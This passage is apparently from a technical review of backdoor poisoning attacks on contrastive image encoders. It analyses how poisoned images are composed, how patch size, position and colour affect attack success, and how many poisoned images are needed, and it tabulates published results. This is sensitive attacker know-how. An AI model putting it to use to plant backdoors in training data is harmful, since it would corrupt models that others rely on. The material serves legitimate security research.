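By Pythagoras, the length of $v$ is $\sqrt{\alpha^2+\|v_{\perp}\|^2}$. The cosine similarity is the dot product divided by both lengths:

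$$\cos(v,u)=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha^2+\|v_{\perp}\|^2}}$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.6 and the orthogonal part has length 0.8, so the similarity is 0.6. If training halves the orthogonal part to 0.4, the similarity rises to 0.6/0.72, or 0.83. Doubling $\alpha$ to 1.2 and leaving the orthogonal part alone also gives 0.83. The contrastive loss compares vectors only after scaling them to length 1, which turns both results into the same vector, with 0.83 along the reference and an orthogonal part of length 0.55, down from 0.8.

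Chen and colleagues treat alignment and compression (their term for shrinking the orthogonal part) as two objectives, and say that earlier poisoning attacks pursue only alignment. The formula does not support that division, because once the similarity is above zero, an encoder that outputs vectors of length 1 cannot raise it without shrinking the orthogonal part.

The attacks differ in which images training pulls towards the target category. SSL-Backdoor patches only images of the target, such as Rottweilers, so no pair of views pulls a patched image of something else, such as a panda, towards them. Noisy Alignment creates such pairs. CorruptEncoder falls between the two because it puts the patch on many backgrounds, which should teach the encoder to ignore the scenery around the patch, but not necessarily another object such as a panda.

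The idea also has precedents. In the patch version of PoisonedEncoder, Liu and colleagues had already joined pictures of airplanes to patched pictures from other categories, but Chen and colleagues leave that attack out of their main comparison. Another precedent is BLTO, introduced in *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization*. Its attacker simulates contrastive training and adjusts a nearly invisible trigger until pictures that carry it get vectors close to the target's. The objective, as Dai and colleagues write it, covers pictures of any category, so BLTO also aims to make a panda with the trigger resemble the target.

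### An attacker who controls training

Chen and colleagues take their objective from *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021), an attack that changes the encoder directly. The attacker fine-tunes a clean encoder and passes it on. Fine-tuning makes the vectors of patched pictures match the vector of a reference image, and keeps the vectors of the reference image and of ordinary pictures close to their original values. By default, the attacker uses one reference image and 50,000 other pictures.

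This attack had an ASR of 99.7% with an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10 and a classifier for STL10. Without the matching term, the ASR was 9.5%, about the same as with a clean encoder. The attack therefore needs the matching term, but because that term both aligns and compresses, the experiment cannot show which of the two effects matters.

Chen and colleagues also built a version closer to ordinary contrastive pretraining. The attacker in this version can insert pairs into the training batches, which someone who only posts images on the web cannot do. Each pair contains a view of a reference image and a view of a patched picture of something outside the target category, and the loss treats them as two views of the same picture.

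### The composed image

Noisy Alignment tries to produce the same pairs through random cropping. The attacker pastes the patch in the center of a picture of something else and puts a reference image of the same size directly next to that picture. The attacker picks one of the four sides at random for each poisoned image, so the arrangement varies, as it does in PoisonedEncoder. The most helpful pairs have the patch in one crop and the reference image in the other.

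Such pairs are a minority. If the two pictures are side by side and both crops are squares 70% as tall as the composed image, each crop has a 23% chance of falling entirely within the left half and the same chance of falling entirely within the right. The two crops therefore land in different halves about 11% of the time. A crop of this size inside the patched half always includes the usual patch.

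In one such pair, the patched view shows a panda and the other shows a Rottweiler. The next poisoned image may have a teapot or a bus in place of the panda. Because only the patch recurs across the patched views, it is their only feature that reliably helps the encoder match them to Rottweilers.

### Results on ImageNet-100

Chen and colleagues pretrained ResNet-18 encoders for 300 epochs with about 650 poisoned images, the standard poisoning rate of 0.5%. Besides the methods already described, they used SimSiam, which resembles BYOL but has no slowly changing second encoder.

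| | MoCo v2 | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, Noisy Alignment | 84.8% | 64.8% | 71.4% | 97.1% |
| ASR, attacker inserts training pairs | 97.3% | 97.7% | 98.5% | 96.1% |
| ASR, BadEncoder | 97.1% | 95.1% | 98.4% | 94.2% |
| Clean accuracy, Noisy Alignment | 68.3% | 70.1% | 79.2% | 66.5% |
| Patched accuracy, Noisy Alignment | 12.2% | 21.1% | 10.8% | 2.6% |

Poisoning images alone matched attacks that control training on SimSiam, but fell 27 to 33 points short of them on BYOL and SimCLR. Noisy Alignment's improvement over SSL-Backdoor, an earlier poisoning attack, was also uneven, at 45.9 points on SimSiam and only 1.2 on BYOL in the same experiments.

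The attacks that control training are not true upper bounds. On CIFAR-10, Noisy Alignment had an ASR of 73% to 86% and beat BadEncoder on three of the four methods. In Jia and colleagues' own experiments on small images, BadEncoder with its default settings always had an ASR of at least 95%, so it may have been poorly tuned for this comparison.

The attack also worked with other networks. With MoCo v2, it reached 86.9% on ResNet-50 and 90.5% on Swin-small, a vision transformer.

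Chen and colleagues then attacked several categories at once, giving each its own patch and half as many poisoned images as the category contained. They used only SimSiam and tried two different sets of categories for each number of targets. The ASR was 97.4% and 98.3% with two categories, 96.7% and 96.5% with three, and 94.3% and 92.7% with four. They attribute the decline to the encoder's limited capacity, but the sets contained different categories, which could also account for a few points. Attacking four categories takes about 2,600 poisoned images, or 2% of the pretraining set. Since SimSiam was also the method most vulnerable to the attack on one category, these results are weak evidence of how well several backdoors would coexist in a MoCo v2 or SimCLR encoder.

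In a further experiment, the reference images came from a different dataset than the pretraining images. The attack weakened as the two datasets became less alike:

| Source of the reference images | MoCo v2 | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|
| 100 other ImageNet categories | 77.1% | 84.3% |
| STL-10 | 59.0% | 52.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 42.9% | 49.8% |

### Several hundred reference images

On ImageNet-100, Noisy Alignment uses about 650 reference images, compared with CorruptEncoder's three, so the attacker is back to the labor of SSL-Backdoor.

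Some of these 650 images may be unnecessary. On CIFAR-10, where the attack used about 2,500 poisoned images, the ASR leveled off at roughly 1,000 reference images and 200 pictures of other things. Chen and colleagues do not report the same test for ImageNet-100. The pictures of other things are easy to find, so the attacker's main difficulty is collecting the reference images.

A large set does protect the attacker against an unlucky choice of image. Jia and colleagues ran BadEncoder with three pictures of trucks, one at a time, and the ASR was 99.7%, 11.6% and 0.2%. With all three together, it was 99.2%. They concluded that the classifier has to recognize at least one reference image correctly. A set of 650 images is far more likely to include one it recognizes than a set of three.

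The difference in the number of target images also complicates the comparison with CorruptEncoder+. With MoCo v2, Noisy Alignment led by about 30 points, but Chen and colleagues ran CorruptEncoder+ with the few published reference images. Some of the lead may come from having more target images rather than from what the patch was pasted on.

### An independent re-run

In May 2026, Dai and colleagues published a re-run of Noisy Alignment and five other attacks. They wanted to see whether a dataset's owner could use such a backdoor as a watermark to show later that somebody had trained on the data. On ImageNet-100, Noisy Alignment came close to 100% with SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam and reached about 85% with MoCo v2. On CIFAR-10, it exceeded 88% with all four methods.

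These results support the claim that the attack is strong, but not the original ranking of the methods, since SimCLR went from the weakest result to one of the strongest. The encoders were also much less accurate than those of Chen and colleagues, with 32% to 51% accuracy on clean ImageNet-100 images.

Another of their measurements fits badly with a success rate near 100%. They trained classifiers on the ImageNet-100 encoders and compared how often two patched images got the same label with how often two clean ones did. If nearly every patched image were labeled as the target, the share of matching pairs should have risen by almost 1, but it rose by at most 0.01. Dai and colleagues measured the attack success rate on the encoders themselves, so the later classifiers may have lost much of the effect. The re-run is therefore better evidence about the encoder than about the predictions of a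 classifier built on it.

Dai and colleagues also point out that the composed images are conspicuous. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical to the original, these images scored 0.22 on ImageNet-100, while images with only a pasted patch scored 0.99. Someone checking the training set would not have the originals for comparison, but might well notice several hundred images that each join two pictures.

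Zhou and colleagues' 2026 attack on image clustering relies on the patch being visible in both views. They cite Noisy Alignment but do not use its composed images.

### Whether suppression causes the success

Chen and colleagues hypothesize that earlier attacks are weak because they do not suppress the features of a patched picture's original subject, such as a panda. As their main evidence, they collected the feature vectors of patched pictures into a matrix and plotted its singular values, which measure how widely the vectors spread along each of several hundred independent directions. The vectors spread in many directions if the encoder still records the pandas, teapots and buses under the patch, but most of the singular values are small if it discards them. They report that most are small, and a second plot shows the vectors of patched pictures moving toward the center of the reference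 images during training.

But any successful attack would produce some collapse. If a patch causes images of pandas, teapots and buses all to be classified as "Rottweiler", the patched images' vectors must lie in the same region, regardless of how the encoder learned to put them there.

The BYOL results offer a better comparison because SSL-Backdoor and Noisy Alignment had almost the same ASR, 70.2% and 71.4%. Patched accuracy was 24.1% with SSL-Backdoor and 10.8% with Noisy Alignment, so Noisy Alignment did more to suppress what the pictures showed. In this case, the stronger suppression barely raised ASR, because almost all the additional errors went to categories other than the target.

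Dai and colleagues measured how much the average similarity between pictures of different things rises when all of them carry the trigger. Their CIFAR-10 results, across four pretraining methods, also count against a simple link between collapse and success:

| Attack | ASR | Rise in average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | 13–39% | 0.05–0.16 |
| BLTO | 91–93% | 0.07–0.13 |
| Noisy Alignment | above 88% | 0.14–0.56 |

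BLTO succeeded with about the same rise as SSL-Backdoor, which mostly failed. A strong attack therefore does not require a strong collapse, though a strong collapse may still be how Noisy Alignment works. In CTRL, a frequency attack, strong collapse and attack success did occur together. With SimCLR, the rise was 0.31 and the ASR was 98%, while with MoCo v2, the rise was less than 0.01 and the attack failed.

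A direct test would replace the pandas and teapots with blank squares and keep the layout, the patch and the reference images the same. The encoder could then still learn the link but would have nothing to suppress. If the ASR on patched pandas stayed the same, suppression would not explain the attack's success.

The nearest published experiment uses captions instead of reference images. Chen and colleagues trained a CLIP model on 50,000 captioned pictures and made the poisoned pairs from 250 pictures, with captions that named the target. The ASR was 100% when the poisoned pictures showed other things and 87.1% when they showed the target itself. This favors their diagnosis, although a picture of the target also lets the model match the caption without using the patch. When they instead trained CLIP on the poisoned images designed for image-only pretraining, the order reversed, and SSL-Backdoor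 reached 99.9% while Noisy Alignment reached 91.3%.

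## How the patch's size, look and position affect success

CorruptEncoder and Noisy Alignment both rely on pairs of crops in which one crop shows the target and the other shows the patch. The size and position of each part of the poisoned image affect how often training produces such a pair. Zhang and colleagues calculated this probability geometrically and used the result to lay out CorruptEncoder's images. According to the geometry, smaller patches make these pairs more likely, but in experiments the attacks need fairly large patches.

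### The chance of a useful pair of crops

In this calculation, a pair of crops is useful if one lies entirely inside the reference object and the other contains the whole patch and none of the object. The pair needs the whole patch but only part of the object because the object is much larger. A small piece of a dog still has a dog's features, but the encoder may not recognize a piece of the patch.

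Zhang and colleagues assume that both crops are squares of the same size, and that every side length from zero up to the shorter side of the image is equally likely. The chance that one given crop shows the object and the other shows the patch is then:

$$p=\frac{1}{S}\int_0^S p_1(s)\,p_2(s)\,ds$$

$$p_1(s)=\frac{(o_w-s)(o_h-s)}{(b_w-s)(b_h-s)},\qquad p_2(s)=\frac{m_w\,m_h}{(b_w-s)(b_h-s)}$$

- $s$ is the side of the crops, and $S$ is the shorter side of the background.
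- $o_w$ and $o_h$ are the width and height of the object, and $b_w$ and $b_h$ are those of the background.
- $p_1$ is the chance that a crop lies inside the object.
- $p_2$ is the chance that a crop contains the whole patch and none of the object.
- $m_w$ and $m_h$ are the distances that a crop can slide sideways and up or down while still meeting the condition for $p_2$.

The top-left corner of a crop can be anywhere in a $b_w-s$ by $b_h-s$ rectangle, whose area is the denominator of both fractions. Each numerator is the area of corner positions that produce the desired crop. $p_1$ is zero when the crop is larger than the object, and $p_2$ is zero when the crop is smaller than the patch.

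If the patch has side $l$, a crop can slide at most $s-l$ pixels in each direction before it cuts into the patch. The object or the edge of the image may stop it sooner. With the object at the left edge and the patch in the center of the free area, the distances are:

$$m_w=\min(s-l,\;b_w-o_w-s),\qquad m_h=\min(s-l,\;b_h-s)$$

Zhang and colleagues prove two theorems about the best layout when the object and the patch are side by side. According to one, the object should touch the edge of the image, and the patch should be in the center of the remaining area. An object away from the edge splits the free area into two strips, only one of which can hold the patch. An off-center patch leaves crops less room to slide on one side, and the extra room on the other side doesn't make up for it.

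According to the other theorem, the background should be exactly as tall as the object. Extra height may give crops more room around the patch, but it also adds useless crop positions, and this second effect is always larger. If the object is above or below the patch, the same results hold with width and height exchanged.

Zhang and colleagues could not derive a formula for the best width, so they calculated $p$ numerically for many widths. They found that $p$ was highest when the background was about twice as wide as the object. A narrower background leaves too little space around the patch, while with a wider one, too many crops miss both the object and the patch.

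### A worked case

Suppose a 100-by-100-pixel object is at the left edge of a background 200 pixels wide and 100 tall. A 20-by-20-pixel patch is in the center of the free half, and each crop is 50 by 50 pixels. The top-left corner of a crop can be anywhere in a 150-by-50-pixel area, which gives 7,500 positions. The crop lies inside the object in 2,500 of them, so $p_1$ is 1/3. A crop that contains the whole patch can shift over a range of 30 pixels horizontally and 30 vertically, so $p_2$ is 900/7,500, or 0.12. The joint probability is 0.04.

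If the patch is 10 pixels from the object, a crop can slide only 10 pixels sideways, which reduces $p_2$ to 0.04 and the joint probability to 0.013. A centered patch with 40-pixel sides leaves 10 pixels of movement in both directions, so $p_2$ is 0.013 and the joint probability is 0.0044.

The table adds two other background widths and the average over all crop sizes, which is the $p$ of the formula.

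| Patch and background | Crops with a side of 50 | Average over all crop sizes |
|---|---|---|
| 20-pixel patch, centered, background 200 wide | 0.040 | 0.022 |
| 20-pixel patch, 10 pixels from the object | 0.013 | 0.008 |
| 40-pixel patch, centered | 0.0044 | 0.011 |
| 20-pixel patch, centered, background 150 wide | 0 | 0.003 |
| 20-pixel patch, centered, background 300 wide | 0.014 | 0.012 |

With 50-pixel crops, doubling the side of the patch cuts the chance of a useful pair to a ninth. Averaged over all crop sizes, the chance only halves, because large crops have plenty of room for either patch. Either of the two crops can be the one that shows the object, so the chance of a useful pair in either order is twice the figure in the table. Even the best of these layouts therefore produces a useful pair less than 5% of the time, but training uses each poisoned image hundreds of times, with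 new crops each time.

Chen and colleagues adapted the calculation for Noisy Alignment, replacing the object with a whole reference image and placing a patched picture of the same size beside it. They average only over crops at least as large as the patch and conclude that the two pictures should touch, which makes the composed image two pictures wide. Their formula also includes a factor for the chance that the two crops do not overlap, but crops that lie inside separate pictures cannot overlap, so the factor is unnecessary. The conclusion holds without it, because at any fixed crop size, a gap between the pictures only adds wasted space.

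### How real crops differ

Real training chooses crops differently. The standard cropping function in PyTorch, a library for training neural networks, draws a random area and aspect ratio, so most crops are not square. According to the forum thread *Is transforms.RandomResizedCrop used for Data Augmentation?*, the usual settings come from the Inception image network, whose developers drew areas evenly between 8% and 100% of the image and aspect ratios between 3/4 and 4/3.

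SimCLR has the same 8% minimum, which is also the default in *main moco*, the training script for MoCo-v3. The MoCo v2 paper does not give a minimum.

In the worked case, an 8% minimum would make the smallest square crop 40 pixels on a side, which would rule out two fifths of the crops that Zhang and colleagues average over in their model. Real training also draws the sizes of the two crops independently.

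The theorem about position does not depend on these assumptions. The center is the best place for the patch at every crop size, so it doesn't matter how often each size occurs, and the same reasoning works for rectangular crops. The theorem about height is less secure because its proof compares backgrounds at a fixed crop size in pixels. Real crops cover a share of the image, so a taller background also gets larger crops.

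The least secure result is that the background should be twice as wide as the object. If the crops are square, with independent sizes and areas evenly distributed above an 8% minimum, the joint probability in the worked case is about 0.028 at twice the object's width, 0.038 at two and a half times and 0.025 at three times. These figures leave out crops too tall to fit in the image. The best width shifts mainly because the two crops can now differ in size, so a small crop inside the object can pair with a large one around the patch. Zhang and colleagues correctly state that their theorems still hold for crops of different sizes, but the factor of two does not.

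They nevertheless found that ASR peaked when the background was twice as wide as the object, or twice as tall in the vertical layouts. Since the more realistic calculation puts the peak elsewhere, ASR probably follows the crop probability only loosely. Pairs that fail the strict definition may also help the attack. The model counts a crop as useless if it contains most of a dog and a strip of background, or if it cuts off a corner of the patch, but the encoder could learn from either kind.

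### Position and layout in experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested the position theorem. They kept the object in its best place and put the patch in the center of the free area, at random within that area, or at random anywhere in the image. The center gave the highest ASR. Moving the object away from its best place also weakened the attack.

In its main experiments, CorruptEncoder places the patch at a random position within the central 0.25 fraction of the free area, rather than at the exact center, to make it harder to detect. The attack reached an ASR of 89.9% on ImageNet100-B with this layout, which is slightly weaker than the one the theorem recommends, so it doesn't need exact placement.

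Results on fixed and varied layouts conflict. Chen and colleagues found that Noisy Alignment had a higher attack success rate when the reference image was on the same side in every poisoned image than when the side was random. They still chose the side at random because they expected this to generalize better. In PoisonedEncoder's tests, varied layouts did better.

The crop model cannot explain the difference, because it gives all four arrangements of two equal squares the same probability. The difference may arise because those tests of PoisonedEncoder used the same chosen picture in every poisoned image, so varying the layout was one of the few ways to make the images differ, whereas Noisy Alignment already uses several hundred different pictures.

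The position problem is different for SSL-Backdoor, which appears to work best when both views show the patch. Saha and colleagues mention only random locations, while Tejankar and colleagues describe a margin of a quarter of the image. For a 50-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image, this margin keeps the patch's left edge between 56 and 118 pixels from the left side of the image, instead of between 0 and 174.

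This difference greatly affects how often the encoder receives the whole patch. With square crops whose areas are spread evenly between 8% and 100% of the image, about 74% of crops contain the whole patch if it stays within the margin, but only about 45% do if it can be anywhere. Someone who reimplemented the attack from the paper's description alone might therefore build a weaker version without realizing it.

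### Larger patches

If only geometry mattered, the attacker should make the patch as small as possible. In the worked case, the average probability rises from 0.011 for a 40-pixel patch to 0.022 for 20 pixels and 0.030 for 10, and it approaches 0.038 as the patch size approaches zero. The formula gives the highest probability for a patch too small to see because it doesn't account for whether the encoder can detect the patch.

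Small patches worked poorly in experiments. Zhang and colleagues found that CorruptEncoder had a high ASR only when the patch was more than about 20 pixels on a side, and they used 40 by default. Noisy Alignment's ASR was above 50% with a 30-by-30-pixel patch and 84.8% with the usual 50-by-50-pixel patch.

The geometric penalty for a larger patch is also smaller than in the original model. With realistic crop areas and an 8% minimum, enlarging the patch from 20 to 40 pixels reduces the joint probability from 0.028 to 0.019, a drop of about a third rather than the original model's half. With a 20% minimum, the probability would fall only from 0.019 to 0.017. Most of the penalty comes from small crops, which can hold a small patch but not a large one, and a higher minimum removes these crops.

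Small patches may also fail because training enlarges crops. In the worked case, the program resizes a 50-pixel crop to 224 pixels, which makes a 20-pixel patch about 90 pixels wide. On a 224-pixel test image, the same patch is 20 pixels wide. The encoder may learn to detect the enlarged patch and still miss the small one at test time.

Captions seem to make small patches more effective. When Zhang and colleagues adapted CorruptEncoder to models trained on captioned pictures, the attack almost always worked for street signs and ski masks, even though its 16-by-16-pixel patch was below the threshold for the image-only attack. The target category is in the caption whichever part of the picture is in view, so this attack does not need one crop of the object and another of the patch. The models also used a larger network, ResNet-50, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the captions.

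Tejankar and colleagues tested SSL-Backdoor with larger patches, using BYOL for training and Rottweiler as the target category. They let the 75-pixel and 100-pixel patches appear anywhere in the image, because patches that large fit poorly within the usual margin. The table adds the estimated share of square crops that contain the whole patch, with crop areas again spread evenly between 8% and 100% of the image.

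| Side of the patch | Share of the image | Position | Crops with the whole patch | False positives | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 pixels | 5% | within the margin | 74% | 1,927 | 38.9% |
| 75 pixels | 11% | anywhere | 40% | 1,588 | 32.1% |
| 100 pixels | 20% | anywhere | 35% | 2,482 | 50.1% |

(The ASRs come from dividing the false positives by 4,950; Tejankar and colleagues print 50.6% for the largest patch.)

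The patch's position changed along with its size at 75 pixels, so the dip there does not show that a medium-sized patch is worse. A patch that can be anywhere appears whole in far fewer crops, which may have cancelled the benefit of its larger size. The dip may also be due to chance, since the count in the 50-pixel run varied by more than this between checkpoints. The increase at 100 pixels is more convincing because it came despite the less favorable position. Very large patches may eventually weaken SSL-Backdoor, but these results do not show it.

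A larger patch also hides more of the test image. A clean encoder's accuracy on patched images fell from 60.6% with the 50-pixel patch to 45.6% with the 100-pixel patch. It produced only 15 to 24 false positives at any patch size, so hiding the image does not by itself cause "Rottweiler" predictions. Hiding the image may still make the attack on a backdoored encoder more effective, because less of the image's real subject is left to influence the prediction.

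These experiments changed the patch size in training and testing together, so they cannot separate the two effects. An attacker who poisoned images with a small patch and then showed the finished classifier a large one might get both a favorable crop probability and a strong signal. None of these teams reports testing this.

### Several patches in one image

Tejankar and colleagues also pasted the patch five times on each poisoned image, so that the patches covered about a quarter of the picture. They used a ViT-B encoder and MoCo-v3, kept the number of poisoned images the same and averaged the results over the ten target categories. False positives rose from 1,709 to 1,997, and the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 34.5% to 40.3%. Patched accuracy fell from 46.9% to 42.0%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 70.7%.

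If SSL-Backdoor depends on both views showing the patch, we would expect an increase with five copies, because many more crops must contain at least one whole patch. But the increase is modest for five times as many patches. With one patch inside the margin, most crops already contained it, so the extra copies could add little. They also covered more of the target object, which the encoder needs to see to link it to the patch.

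The test images in this experiment apparently still carried one patch, since the clean encoder's results are identical to those in the one-patch experiment. The extra patches could therefore help only during training, and they raised the number of false positives by 17%. The 100-pixel patch, which was also larger at test time, produced 29% more false positives than the 50-pixel one. The two comparisons used different encoders and training methods, but they are consistent with a large patch working better partly because it is larger on the test image.

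### Color and pattern

The patch's color also affects success. Zhang and colleagues compared a white patch, a purple one and one with random colors. The multicolored patch gave the highest ASR, which they attribute to its rarity in the pretraining images. White squares are common in photographs, for example as signs, windows and sheets of paper. An encoder has to represent those too, so it is less likely to link a white square to one category. None of the colors or sizes they tried reduced clean accuracy.

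A multicolored patch can still fail. Saha and colleagues used only multicolored patches, but when they pasted them on random categories, the Rottweiler patch caused most of the damage and the ambulance patch caused none. The ambulance patch was also weak in the targeted attacks on MoCo v2 and MoCo-v3, so the patch may explain those results better than the category does. But it was strong with MSF, so how well a pattern works seems to depend on the training method too, and an attacker who does not know the method cannot be sure of choosing a good pattern.

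The trigger does not have to be a patch. Chen and colleagues replaced the square in Noisy Alignment with a blended trigger, a pattern mixed into the picture instead of pasted over one spot. The ASR rose from 82.3% to 88.2%, and clean accuracy changed by only 0.3 points. If a blended pattern extends across the whole picture, each crop of the patched half shows some of it, but few crops show all of it. The higher ASR suggests that the encoder can learn from part of a trigger. If so, the crop formula is too strict because it counts only crops that contain the whole patch.

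## Poisoning rates, and why papers report different success

An attacker must also decide how many poisoned images to make. Researchers usually give this number as a poisoning rate, most often 0.5%, but the same rate can require very different amounts of work. Published success rates at 0.5% also vary, from 5.5% to 50.9% for SSL-Backdoor with MoCo v2 on sets of 100 ImageNet categories.

### Three quantities behind one percentage

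An attacker who patches 650 pictures of Rottweilers in ImageNet-100 has patched 0.5% of the pretraining set and half of the category. The number of images, the share of the set and the share of the category could each matter for a different reason. More patched images give the encoder more varied examples from which to link the patch to the dog. A larger share of the set makes the patch appear more often during training. A larger share of the category leaves the encoder fewer unpatched pictures from which to learn what a Rottweiler looks like.

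The three quantities come apart when the dataset changes:

| Pretraining set | Images per category | 0.5% of the set | Half of one category |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (50,000 images) | 5,000 | 250 images | 2,500 images, or 5% of the set |
| ImageNet-100 (127,000) | 1,300 | 650 images | 650 images, or 0.5% |
| ImageNet-1k (1.3 million) | 1,300 | 6,500 images | 650 images, or 0.05% |

On ImageNet-1k, an attacker who patches every picture of one category reaches only 0.1%. A rate of 0.5% would take five whole categories.

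Chen and colleagues used about 2,500 poisoned images on CIFAR-10 and gave the rate as 0.5%, but 2,500 of 50,000 is 5%. The poisoned images made up half of the target category, a share they seem to have carried over from ImageNet-100. They also understated the rate tenfold in their experiment with captions, giving 250 of 50,000 images as 0.05% instead of 0.5%.

The CIFAR-10 error matters when comparing papers. With MoCo v2, SSL-Backdoor had an ASR of 67.6% in the experiments of Chen and colleagues and about 13% in those of Dai and colleagues. Chen's team had patched five times as many images as Dai's, even though it printed a lower rate than the 1% Dai's team gave. The extra images do not fully explain the difference, since the two teams' results with BYOL were almost the same (40.1% and 39%). Tejankar and colleagues give a rate of 0.5% for their own CIFAR-10 test but no count, so they may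 have patched 250 airplanes or 2,500.

The poisoned share of the category is harder to define for composed images. CorruptEncoder adds images to the dataset instead of altering existing ones, and its 650 images show only three different objects.

### Success at lower and higher rates

Saha and colleagues tested SSL-Backdoor with MoCo v2 on ImageNet-100 at poisoning rates of 1%, 0.5%, 0.2%, 0.1% and 0.05%. At 1%, where every image of the target category carried the patch, the attack produced an average of 1,683 false positives, an attack success rate (ASR) of 34%. At 0.5%, it produced an average of 461, or 9.3%. The count kept falling at lower rates, and at 0.05%, or about 65 images, it was almost the same as with a clean encoder.

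Halving the poisoning rate from 1% to 0.5% removed almost three quarters of the false positives. The fall may be so steep because the change halves the number of patched pictures and also gives the encoder 650 clean pictures of the target, where before it had none.

False positives fell less steeply with a stronger encoder. Using MoCo-v3 and ViT-B, Tejankar and colleagues found 2,536 false positives (51.2%) at a 1% poisoning rate and 1,709 (34.5%) at 0.5%, a drop of about a third. The lowest rate at which an attack works therefore probably depends on the training method and the network, so the 0.05% limit applies only to MoCo v2 on ResNet-18.

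Attacks that compose their poisoned images seem to need fewer of them. Chen and colleagues report that Noisy Alignment still had an ASR above 50% at a poisoning rate of 0.2%, or about 250 images. Zhang and colleagues report that the ASR of CorruptEncoder rises quickly with the poisoning rate and then levels off. On Pets, CorruptEncoder+ still had an ASR of 88.4% when only 260 of its 650 poisoned images contained the patch.

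Kuniyilh and Machacy write in their review that attacks on contrastive learning need far smaller poisoning rates than attacks on training with labels. Their main example, the attack by Carlini and Terzis, uses captions. For attacks that use only images, the evidence is mixed. Chen and colleagues trained labeled classifiers on the poisoned images of SSL-Backdoor and measured an attack success rate of 24.8% on ImageNet-100, lower than with any of their four contrastive methods (33.9% to 70.2%). On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded more often with labeled training (80.9%) than with contrastive training (40.1% to 69.2%). Both comparisons use a single poisoning rate and correctly labeled images, and an attacker who can also change labels has a much easier task.

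### Number of images or share of the set

How practical the attack is depends heavily on which of the three quantities determines success. He et al. pretrained on 940 million Instagram images. If the attack needs 0.5% of a set that size, the attacker would have to place 4.7 million poisoned images in it. If it needs 650 images, about 0.00007% of the set, one person could make them in an afternoon. Saha et al. suggest that a few hundred might be enough, since a large collection can contain many poisoned images even at a low rate.

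None of these teams varied one quantity while holding the other two fixed. In the rate tests on ImageNet-100, all three changed together. A few pairs of experiments come close to separating their effects, but the experiments in each pair also differ in other ways.

| Experiment | Patched images | Share of the set | Share of the category | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2, ImageNet-100, ten targets | 1,300 | 1% | 100% | 34.0% |
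| MoCo v2, ImageNet-1k, Rottweiler | 1,300 | 0.1% | 100% | 2.0% |
| MoCo v2, ImageNet-1k, ten kinds of cat | 1,300 | 0.1% | 10% of each | 3.1% (Egyptian cat alone) |
| BYOL, ImageNet-100, ten targets | 650 | 0.5% | 50% | 42.0% |
| BYOL, ImageNet-100 plus a dish from Food101 | 700 | 0.55% | 100% | 62.5% |

The first two rows have the same number of patched images and the same share of the category, but in the second row the patched images' share of the whole training set is a tenth as large, and the ASR drops from 34% to 2%. This is the best available evidence that a fixed number of patched images becomes less effective in a larger set. It is still a poor test, because ImageNet-1k includes several other dog breeds, and the classifier assigned many of the patched test images to them.

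In the second and third rows, the count and the share of the set stay the same, but the patch is spread over ten categories. The attack did not get weaker, so an attacker apparently doesn't need to patch most of a single category if the categories look alike. In the last two rows, the share of the category doubles and the ASR rises by about 20 points, but the food classifier also had 700 labeled images per category instead of about 13.

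A cleaner experiment would patch 650 Rottweiler images and pretrain twice, once with the other 650 Rottweiler images in the dataset and once without them. Adding unrelated images in steps would show how the attack's success changes as the poisoned share of the dataset shrinks. These results would be more useful for understanding attacks on web-scale datasets than another test that poisons 0.5% of ImageNet-100.

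### Five results for the same attack

The table compares results for SSL-Backdoor with MoCo v2, ResNet-18 and a rate of 0.5%. Dashes mark details that the papers do not give.

| Source | ASR | Clean accuracy | Epochs | Labels used | Targets | Patch side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues | 9.3% | 50.1% | 200 | 1% | 10 | 50 pixels |
| Tejankar and colleagues | 14.2% | 50.0% | 200 | 1% | 10 | 50 pixels |
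| Zhang and colleagues, ImageNet100-A | 5.5% | 70.2% | 200 | 10% | 1 | 40 pixels |
| Zhang and colleagues, ImageNet100-B | 14.3% | 61.4% | 200 | – | 1 | 40 pixels |
| Chen and colleagues | 50.9% | 67.9% | 300 | – | – | 50 pixels |

The first two rows are the closest to a true repeat, since Tejankar and colleagues used the published training code with the same ten categories and patches. The average number of false positives rose by about half. More than four fifths of the increase came from three categories: American lobster (653 in the original and 1,599 in the re-run), Rottweiler (458 and 1,094) and tabby cat (1,480 and 1,902). Ambulance and pickup truck were the weakest targets both times. The choice of category and patch has a fairly stable effect with MoCo v2, but the result for a single category can more than double in a re-run.

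The BYOL results were even less stable. The average rose from 29.1% to 42.0%, while false positives for vacuum cleaner rose from 289 to 3,210 and those for laptop fell from 1,823 to 356. Judged by these counts, laptop was a far better target than vacuum cleaner in the first paper and a far worse one in the second. Tejankar and colleagues averaged five classifier runs for each result, so chance in classifier training is unlikely to be the cause. They also changed how they trained the BYOL classifier, but a change that generally helped the attack would not explain why one count rose and the other fell. Most of this variation probably arises during pretraining.

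The two results from Zhang and colleagues used different classifiers and different target categories, the Greater Swiss Mountain dog and the African hunting dog. Both results lie well within the range of 1.9% to 29.9% that Saha and colleagues found for single categories, so neither needs a special explanation. The pretraining set also contained clean pictures of the mountain dog but none of the hunting dog, which may have helped the attack using the hunting dog.

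The patch could have lowered both figures. It was smaller than usual, and Zhang and colleagues filled it with random pixel values, while the original patches consist of soft blotches that should survive blurring and resizing better. But CorruptEncoder worked well with the new patch, so the encoder was able to learn it.

### The result of 50.9%

The result from Chen and colleagues is much harder to explain. It is higher than the MoCo v2 result for any single category in the two earlier studies with ten targets, where the maximum was 29.9% in the original and 38.4% in the re-run. An easy target category alone therefore probably doesn't explain it.

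The number of labels is the only candidate explanation that researchers have tested on its own. When Saha and colleagues raised the share of labels from 1% to 10%, the average ASR with MoCo v2 rose from 9.3% to 12.2%. In the early version of their paper, a classifier trained on all the labels had an average ASR of 11.5% over five targets at the same poisoning rate. Chen's team probably used many labels, since their clean accuracy was 67.9%, but on this evidence labels account for only a few percentage points of the average ASR. The effect can be larger for a single category. With Rottweiler as the target, the same increase in labels raised the ASR from 9.3% to 26.5%.

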